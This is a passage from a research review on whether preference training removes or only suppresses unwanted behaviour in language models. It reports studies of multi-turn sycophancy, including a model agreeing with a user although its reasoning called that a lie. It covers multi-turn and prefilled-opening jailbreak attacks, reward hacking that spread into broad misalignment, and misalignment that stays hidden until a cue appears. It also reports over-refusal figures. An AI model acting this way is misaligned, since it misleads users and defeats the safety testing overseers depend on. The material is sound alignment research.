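The model's own earlier words can also change what it does next. In Jordan's experiments, Claude Opus 5 complied more often after it had refused a more extreme request. An older study, *Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models* (Pop, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024), compared polite refusals by the model with explicit rebuttals in role-play exercises designed to draw out bad behaviour. Rebuttals were significantly better at preventing the behaviour in later turns. They also nearly eliminated cases where the model's output was unethical but its reasoning looked ethical or disappeared.

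The models in that study are now old, and nobody seems to have built the comparison into a likelihood penalty. Still, the study suggests that developers should care which refusal they mark as favoured, since a polite refusal and a rebuttal may suppress a harmful answer equally well in the first reply but not in the third. Models don't always stay consistent with what they have already said, though. The helpful-only models described above often expressed regret immediately after complying.

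### Agreement before and after an answer

Sycophancy is the best-studied case because the user can apply the same pressure before or after the model answers. In a single-turn test, the question includes the user's wrong opinion. Irpan and colleagues found that DPO reduced sycophancy in four of five models on this kind of test. In a multi-turn test, the model answers first and the user then objects.

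How often a model resists a wrong suggestion in a question can be a poor guide to how often it keeps a correct answer after the user objects. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, tested 19 models on ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions. When the question contained a wrong suggestion, Gemma-3-27B resisted it 92.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 92.1%. When the user instead objected to a correct answer, Gemma switched to the user's wrong answer 51.3% of the time and Qwen 14.7%.

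An extra turn does not always make a model more sycophantic, because the effect also depends on what the user says. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure on three models. Opinions spread over several rounds changed more answers than an opinion given in one round, but pushback without any content had the least effect on Mistral-7B (10.7%) and Gemma-2-9B (0.8%).

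Preference training can reduce sycophancy across several turns while increasing it in single-prompt tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. During the DPO stage of Tülu 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers under rebuttal fell from 50.9% to 45.1%, while agreement with opinions stated in a single prompt rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. However, the rebuttals concerned mathematics and medicine, while the opinions concerned politics, philosophy and language research, so the difference in subject could explain the result instead of the difference in turns.

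### Twenty-five turns of pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer arguments. One model played a user who was confidently wrong, never conceded, and had to make a new argument at every turn. It chose from 24 tactics, such as appeals to popularity or emotion, and responded to the tested model's last message. The conversation ended when the tested model collapsed or after 25 turns.

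A model collapsed when it asserted the user's false belief as a general truth. Half of the 200 conversations began with a question that contained a factual error, and half with a request for advice that rested on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn.

| | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
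| **Factual errors** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| **Stereotypes** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 54% | 57% | 60% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
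| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |

A test that stopped at turn 5 would have missed many of these failures and given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes. The factual rows include 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model never gave the correct position, which reflects ignorance rather than pressure.

These figures are cumulative, so their rise does not show that the models became more likely to collapse as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 collapsed in 42 of the 100 factual conversations by turn 5. It collapsed in 20 of the remaining 58 over the next five turns, but in only 2 of the 30 left at turn 15. Its risk per turn therefore fell as the argument continued. The most likely reason is that the model gave up its weakest positions early, leaving those that were hard to shift.

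Scores for individual turns can show replies getting worse as a conversation continues. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) rated the safety of models' replies in Japanese medical conversations, and the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Part of this drop may be because later messages in a test of this kind are harder to answer safely.

How the user applied pressure made a large difference in SPINE. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of factual conversations with the adaptive user, compared with 20% when fixed scripts were used instead. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 26.2% for all tactics together. This is only a correlation, because the simulated user chose its tactics in response to the conversation.

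In most collapses, the model could still produce the right answer. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that four of the models wrote before replying. The correct position still appeared in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro maintained until turn 12 that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, not their weight. It then agreed with the user, although it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

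The definition of collapse was strict, so the rates may understate the problem. One model advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, and this counted as holding firm because the model had not endorsed the stereotype outright. But real users may behave differently from the simulated one. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same experiment with 530 people and with a model imitating each of them, and found that the simulated conversations developed differently from the human ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was also SPINE's simulated user, its judge and one of the models it tested, though a human annotator agreed with the judge on 88% of 100 replies.

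Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better because developers train against endorsing them, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a correct fact against a stubborn user. This is plausible, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training.

### Penalties learned from single replies

The DPO model that Zhao and colleagues trained is the clearest example of suppression that worked in a single turn but didn't last through a conversation. Training made it much less likely to continue a harmful answer an attacker had started, but no less likely to comply when the attacker built up to the request over several turns.

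Li and colleagues ran a similar test for *TRACE* with 400 single-turn pairs, each matching a harmful request with a safe response and a harmful response. They then applied seven multi-turn attacks to Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. DPO lowered the average harmful-answer rate by only one to three percentage points in each model, from starting rates of 56% to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data had about the same effect in Gemma and Qwen and almost none in Llama.

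This evidence is weaker than it looks, because DPO also had mixed results on the two single-turn attacks. Harmful answers became rarer in Gemma, but in each of the other models they became more common on at least one attack. Training had therefore produced little suppression in single replies that could carry over to a longer conversation. Several figures for other methods in the paper also repeat exactly from one model to another, which is a reason not to rely on small differences.

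The more interesting result is that Li and colleagues' own method brought the average multi-turn rate down to about 27% in all three models with the same single-turn pairs. It changes how training treats individual tokens. For each token j of the safe response, they compare the log-probability under the original model with that under a copy whose refusal direction they have removed. The difference, r<sub>j</sub>, is large for tokens that belong to a refusal. They then add a discounted share of the differences that follow:

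$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

Suppose a response starts with "I cannot", r is 0.1 for "I" and 2 for "cannot", λ is 0.5, and later tokens add nothing to the scores. "Cannot" then scores 2, and "I" scores 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1. Because "I" leads to a refusal, training puts more weight on it than it would if it scored each token alone.

The method penalises the harmful response at selected positions, along with other tokens to which the model assigns high probability there, because an ordinary penalty lets alternatives it does not cover gain probability. Weighting the safe response contributed more, however. Without the weighting, Llama's average rate rose from 27.1% to 50.4%, compared with 34.9% without the penalty on the harmful response. Adding only the weighting to DPO cut its average from 58.9% to 41.3%.

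Training on single-turn pairs can therefore have an effect that lasts over several turns, but plain DPO appears to produce little of it. The improvement came with more over-refusal, as Llama refused 5.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest before training and 17.2% afterwards.

### When preference pairs make a model give way

A likelihood penalty can also change later turns in unintended ways. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first. The researchers then objected to their answers in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data, abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before its DPO stage and 32% afterwards.

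Only 4% of the DPO data were multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found no example in which the model wrongly gave in to an objection. The favoured responses were also no more likely to agree with users in general. A judge model detected agreement in 5.9% of them and 6.4% of the disfavoured responses.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, the favoured response came from Qwen3-32B and the disfavoured one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Developers use this approach, called delta learning, because the larger model usually writes better answers. But Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as sycophantic under this test. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the two models' responses, apparently including traits that aren't visible in any single pair.

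Blank and colleagues checked this by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. In one check, they reversed the labels on the original delta-learning responses, so that training favoured the smaller model's answers, and sycophancy fell to 0.6%. Training on single-turn pairs had thus almost eliminated a multi-turn behaviour, even though the pairs contained no mention of it. However, a developer would be unlikely to want to train a model to favour worse answers in general.

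ORPO and five other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Supervised fine-tuning on the favoured responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. In this case, the comparison with disfavoured responses, and not just the favoured text, made the behaviour worse.

Filtering out 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy left it about as high, which suggests that a faint signal ran through the whole dataset. Drawing responses from a wider pool of models seems safer. Tülu 3's DPO data came from such a pool, and both Blank and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found that its DPO stage made the model slightly less likely to give way under pushback.

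The two studies differ more on OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues found that its DPO stage raised the rate at which the model gave way only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their test used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave way most of the time before DPO, which left less room for an increase. Across three models and three tests, the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of the sycophancy to earlier training.

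Human ratings can have a similar effect to model-written pairs. Kirk and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on ratings from the PRISM collection. People preferred the resulting model in conversation, but it was also more sycophantic.

### Rewarding resistance

Developers can instead train a model directly to resist pressure. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pressure, What Pressure?* using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Rewarding a model just for keeping its answer would teach it to be stubborn, so they paired each question with two opposing pieces of evidence. They also added pressure from a supposed authority, always in favour of the same opinion. A good model should ignore the authority and change its position when the evidence changes.

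The reward had five parts. One decreased when the model's answer under pressure contradicted its answer without pressure. Three rewarded the model for following the evidence, taking a clear position when the evidence opposed the user, and getting facts right. The last penalised vague or automatic agreement.

The researchers tested the models on two forms of pressure that were absent from training. In one, the question suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the user asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. The table shows sycophancy before and after training.

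| | Wrong answer suggested in the question | "Are you sure?" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% → 55.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% |

Mohsin and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 15 to 17 percentage points for suggested answers and 0 to 4 points for follow-ups. The follow-up rate had little room to fall because the models were almost never sycophantic there before training. In relative terms, training removed about a fifth of the sycophancy on suggested answers and well over half of it on follow-ups in the four models that showed any. With 200 questions per test, each follow-up rate is based on at most a dozen sycophantic answers, so these rates are weak evidence for or against an effect on the second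 turn.

The supervised stage before GRPO trained the models on the answers they gave without pressure. It was meant to help them hold their positions under pressure, but it had the opposite effect. On opinion questions under the strongest pressure, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position 88.7% of the time at the start, 74.1% after the supervised stage and 95.2% after GRPO.

### Practising the argument

Zhang and colleagues' method, Pressure-Tune, also uses supervised fine-tuning but includes the pressure in the training conversations. Each of its 11,190 examples contains a science question, a correct answer and an objection from a user who prefers a wrong answer. The target response explains why the user is wrong and repeats the correct answer. The researchers gave a stronger model the correct answer and had it write these explanations.

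The table gives results on held-out ARC-Challenge questions. The first column shows how often a model that had answered correctly did not switch to the user's wrong answer. The second shows how often the model did not follow a wrong suggestion inside the question.

| | After an objection | Suggestion in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% → 88.0% | 7.2% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% → 58.3% | 58.1% → 73.7% |
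| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% → 80.6% | 65.1% → 72.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.8% → 38.0% | 24.3% → 33.3% |

Resistance improved most in the format the models were trained on, but it also improved on single-turn questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed in most models, though Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 80.3% to 76.8%. Zhang and colleagues also report large gains in resistance on GPQA-Diamond, a much harder set of science questions from another source.

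Zhang and colleagues state that the models still respond to valid corrections, but the paper's measures do not support this. The user is wrong in every training example, and the test objections always propose a wrong answer, even when the model's first answer was wrong. A model that had learned to reject every objection would therefore get a perfect score. Mohsin and colleagues, whose evidence points the other way, guard against this problem, and Zhang and colleagues could easily do the same by adding conversations in which the user is right.

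### Adding conversations to the preference data

Most preference datasets contain few multi-turn conversations, and adding even a small number may help. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) added multi-turn examples to the training of OLMo 3 7B. Its test, like MT-Bench, measures ability rather than suppression. A judge compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. If the reply in conversation wins less than 50% of the time, the earlier turns made it worse.

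After DPO on single-turn pairs alone, OLMo won 35.0% of these comparisons. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations, less than 5% of the preference data, raised this to 41.2%. A larger and more varied set of 20,000 brought the total gain to 9.2 points. The resulting win rate of 44.2% was still below 50%, so conversations still made the model's replies somewhat worse. Supervised fine-tuning on extra conversations gained up to 12.8 points but lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following, which DPO left almost unchanged.

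Graf and colleagues build conversations by taking an existing prompt, having a model write related or reworded user messages, and placing these before the prompt. Because the original request still comes last, an existing preference pair can keep its two responses. Graf and colleagues did not try this for suppression, but a developer could put harmless turns before a harmful request in the same way and train the model to refuse at the end. The data would also need conversations that end in harmless requests, so that the model does not learn to refuse after any long conversation.

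They created their new preference pairs through delta learning, partly with Qwen3-32B writing the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Pairing those two models increased sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments. Extra conversations of this kind could therefore make a model better at following a discussion but also quicker to abandon a correct answer, and a test of general ability would show only the improvement.

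## Is the behaviour removed or only held back?

An unwanted behaviour that returns late in a conversation must still have been available to the model. A behaviour that never returns in testing may be available too, because a low score is compatible with three different results of training:

- *Removal*: the model can no longer produce the behaviour without learning it again.
- *A learned bypass*: the parts of the model that produce the behaviour are intact, but the model no longer activates them.
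- *A context-dependent rule*: the model suppresses the behaviour in some contexts, such as ordinary chat, and still shows it in others.

### Toxic text in a small model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-2-medium, a small older model, before and after using DPO to make its text less abusive. They built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences, each with an ordinary continuation as the favoured response and a toxic one as the disfavoured. After training, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

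To find the parts of the model that promote toxicity, they first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether a text is toxic. It was right 94% of the time. The probe also defines a direction, so that moving the internal state along it makes toxic words more likely. They then searched the MLP blocks for neurons that push the state that way. Each block contains 4,096 neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

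$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here x is the internal state, and the key k<sub>i</sub> determines how strongly neuron i activates. The value vector v<sub>i</sub> is what the neuron adds to the state. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of them raised the probability of swear words and insults, and subtracting one from the model's final state reduced toxicity to 0.305.

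DPO hardly changed these neurons. Every set of weights in the trained model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the toxic neurons activated less, because the internal state reaching them had shifted. In an invented example with two-number vectors, a toxic neuron has key (1, 0.5) and receives the state (2, 1). Their dot product is 2.5, so the neuron adds about 2.5 times its value vector. If training shifts the state by (−3, 0), the dot product becomes −0.5 and the neuron adds almost nothing, although its weights are the same.

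This shift, or offset, came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of their value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive on any given text. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of what it adds. If 10,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by 0.003, together they add 10,000 × (−0.1) × 0.003 = −3, which is the whole shift in the example.

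Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model to avoid activating the toxic neurons but left them in place. A small edit to the trained model's weights brought toxicity back to about its original level.

The near-identical weights are weak evidence by themselves, since small changes in many weights can add up to a large change in what a model can do. The lower activations and the restored toxicity are stronger evidence. The result may be clearer than usual because the researchers generated the toxic training responses by steering the model with the same probe they later used to find the toxic neurons.

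There is also a theoretical reason to expect an offset, since training on a pair of tokens moves the internal state along the difference between their unembeddings, as in the earlier example of "No" and "Never". *MetaSteer* (2026) adds that, under a local approximation, DPO shifts the state roughly the same way for every prompt. The exact result covers only a single pair of tokens, so varied responses may well need more than one direction.

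### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

A later study that Lee co-authored, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), disputes part of this account. It repeated the training on GPT-2-medium and three larger models. It then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this change alone should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

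| Toxicity score | Original | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2-medium, about 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. (The scores for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones because the two studies used different automatic scorers.)

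The rest of the effect came from slight changes in activation across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, but the net effect was a reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. The last column of the table shows the result of changing all four groups together. These groups make up about half of all MLP neurons, so it is not surprising that they reproduce most of the effect, and the result mainly confirms how widely the effect is spread.

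Both studies find that DPO changes a model slightly in many places, but they differ on why this lowers toxicity. In the first account, the offset matters because it keeps the activation of a few toxic neurons low. In the second, most of the small changes move the output away from toxic words without going through those neurons. Yang and colleagues still describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked" and expect that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. They base this prediction on how thinly the changes are spread. Their experiments measured how toxicity fell and did not test whether it could return.

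Neither study examined refusals. The models had no assistant training and only continued a text, so DPO only had to make some words less likely. There is also no equivalent result for ORPO, because Nguyen and colleagues examined where ORPO-trained models compute a refusal, not whether the components that produce harmful answers remain after training.

### Why refusals depend on the first few words

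For refusals, much of the change from safety training is at the start of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their developers' safety-trained versions. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

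Even the base models gave far fewer harmful answers when their responses began with a refusal. Without that opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers started the response with a short refusal phrase and let the model continue, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the phrase. In the text that base models are trained on, "I cannot fulfill" rarely precedes a set of instructions. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by making the first few tokens of a refusal likely.

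Qi and colleagues also compared each safe model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safe models often continued it. This looks more like a bypass than removal, because the models' ability to write the rest of the answer is largely unchanged.

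These models had been through a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so a likelihood penalty cannot explain the result. Qi and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses for supervised fine-tuning don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what would follow one.

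*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a gradient-based explanation that covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a loss raises or lowers a token's log-probability, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.2 and a word near the end has 0.95, because the preceding words make it nearly inevitable. The gradients are then proportional to 0.8 and 0.05, so the first word's is 16 times as large. The same applies to a disfavoured response, whose later words also follow predictably from its opening.

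The formal version of this argument assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. That still leaves a substantial training signal, so the argument explains why early tokens change most but not why later ones would hardly change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all give later tokens a weaker training signal.

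### Can DPO reach further into a response?

DPO can suppress a behaviour to different depths depending on the training procedure. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) edited the refusals out of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, then trained the edited models with either standard DPO or a version that takes the preference pairs in order of difficulty. The ordered version runs in three stages, and the model produced by each stage becomes the reference model for the next.

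They measured depth by calculating how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in the unsafe, disfavoured responses from held-out pairs. At positions 20 to 100, the average fall was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged training. A fall of 3.3 makes a typical token about 27 times less likely, so even standard DPO had an effect well beyond the first few words.

Staged training strengthened suppression throughout the response, not specifically at later tokens. Compared with standard DPO, total suppression was about three times as large, and suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as large. One likely reason is that changing the reference model lets the model move further from its starting point. DPO's training signal on a preference pair weakens as the model moves away from the reference on that pair, and each new reference resets it.

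The stronger suppression came with safer behaviour on prompts from other sources. Averaged over the three models and three outside collections, the harmful-answer rate was 23.5% after standard DPO and 9.9% after staged training, with almost no over-refusal on XSTest. On held-out pairs, however, staged training did little better than standard DPO, raising the share in which the model gave the safe response the higher probability by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

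When Kumar and colleagues started the response with a harmful opening, the average harmful-answer rate was 45% after standard DPO and 23% after staged training. Standard DPO failed this often even though it had made unsafe tokens 27 times less likely at those depths. But that measurement covers only the exact words of the disfavoured responses, and a model can write a harmful answer in other words. They did not measure how probable those alternatives were.

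A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent internally that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and read the model's internal state there. A simple classifier could use that state to separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the response went on. The state at the last ordinary word gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that shallow training does not teach the model to stop when it detects harm.

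### Behaviour that returns with a cue

The experiments so far intervened in the model or its response, but a suppressed behaviour can also come back when a user's prompt merely resembles the original training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this with supervised fine-tuning in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They built on an earlier finding that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can cause broader misalignment, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice in answers unrelated to code.

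To test whether good data could prevent this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with varying amounts of helpful, harmless chat. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collected 100 answers to each. In a second test, they asked the same questions but told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code.

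| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, 10% good data was enough to make the models look safe, even though the other 90% was insecure code. With the code format, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers almost as often with 80% good data as with 10%, so even a large share of good data did not remove the misalignment. These answers went beyond bad code, since the questions were about subjects such as money, boredom and gender roles.

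In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were normal otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the question mentioned the sea, 4.3% of its answers about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry" were misaligned, as were 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip.

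This result suggests that the models learned a rule that depends on the subject of the question. It helps to rule out the simpler explanation that good data works only on prompts similar to itself. Questions about money and boredom are about equally far from ordinary recipes whether or not they mention the sea, so if distance from the good data were the cause, both versions of each question should have produced misaligned answers. The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1, which also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

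Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies or by changing what it does when certain features are present. Good examples contradict a general tendency to misbehave, but not a tendency to misbehave only when code is present. This conditional rule fits both the good and the bad examples, and no term in the loss penalises it.

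### Does further training remove the rule?

The researchers also tried to reverse the misalignment by training GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions was close to zero. With the code format, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

This remaining effect is real but small, and the comparison with the mixed data matters more than the fact that it isn't zero. The later training greatly reduced misalignment in the code format too, even though none of its examples used that format. Suppression therefore partly carried over to the context where the behaviour was strongest. The result was similar with a different source of harmless data, and misalignment with the code format also persisted after the harmless training in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

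It can be hard to guess what will bring a behaviour back. In one test of inoculation prompting, which makes bad behaviour seem requested, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But many did when instructed in the system prompt never to adopt unexpected characters, though the rate varied greatly between training runs. A developer who tested only the training instruction and close paraphrases would have missed this.

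Training a model on its own responses reduced the spread of misalignment to unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions under the exact training prompt. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. The benefit was less consistent in other models.

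All of this work used supervised fine-tuning, with no disfavoured responses. The closest case to preference training is a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), summarised by Dubiński and colleagues. In that study, a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and became more broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

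This case is closer because human preferences drove the suppression, but the method was still reinforcement learning, not a likelihood penalty. The model may have learned to behave well in chats and badly in agentic tasks, or the safety training may not have generalised to agentic tasks because it never covered them. Testing the model on agentic tasks that look nothing like those on which it learned to cheat would be one way to distinguish these explanations. If it were still misaligned on those tasks, limited coverage would be the better explanation.

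DPO and ORPO could leave the same ambiguity if every preference pair is a chat.

### Which observations would tell them apart?

Ordinary test prompts can't distinguish between removal, a bypass and a context-dependent rule, but other observations can. The table gives the results expected under each explanation.

| Observation | Removal | Learned bypass | Context-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
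| Ordinary test prompts | Behaviour absent | Behaviour absent | Behaviour absent |
| Prompts with features of the original training data | Absent | Absent, unless the features weaken the bypass | Present |
| The parts that produced the behaviour | Gone or changed | Intact but inactive | Active when the cue is present |
| Brief training on unrelated, harmless data | Still absent | May return | May return without the cue |

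The last two columns can both apply to the same model, because a bypass is a way of suppressing a behaviour and a context-dependent rule determines when the model suppresses it. The offset in GPT-2 would be both if it appeared only on some kinds of prompt. Lee and colleagues measured toxicity on one collection of prompts, so their results don't show whether it does.

Each observation also needs a comparison model. A strange format might make any model misbehave, so it matters that the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in the code format. Editing a model's weights can create a behaviour as well as uncover one. To show that an edit has restored a behaviour, researchers would need to apply the same edit to a similar model that never had the behaviour and find that it does not appear.

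Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, trained models to forget particular texts and then briefly fine-tuned them again. In Yi-6B, one method based on gradient ascent cut accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. A single pass of training on that text brought accuracy back to about 77%. This recovery alone is weak evidence that the information had survived, because a model can also learn a text from scratch. But accuracy also recovered, more slowly, when the researchers trained on other text, which is difficult to explain unless some of the information was still there.

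Xu and colleagues tested NPO, a preference-style penalty with no favoured responses, among other methods. In one setting it caused a mild loss of the targeted knowledge, which retraining easily reversed. They also compared internal representations before and after, because accuracy can collapse while the representations stay almost intact. They found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so lasting removal may be possible, though it was very hard to achieve.

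*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models recovered forgotten facts more readily after training on sentences with a similar structure than after training on the same topic. This held for gradient ascent, NPO and a third unlearning method. These methods had mainly suppressed the standard form of the answers rather than the key words in them. A penalty on refusals or flattery could likewise make the usual phrases rare without removing the underlying tendency.

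Suppressed refusals can leave traces that can be found without retraining the model. Some helpful-only models complied with requests and then disowned their answers. These models had kept some of their old disposition to refuse, and character training reduced it.

For some behaviours, removal would be the wrong goal. A model that has lost the ability to refuse, for example, is no use as a safe assistant. Developers who suppress over-refusal want refusal to depend on whether the request is harmful. They can check this with harmful and harmless requests, each written both in the style of the training prompts and in a new style. The harmless requests would reveal the kind of over-refusal that Gemini showed after Irpan and colleagues' DPO training.
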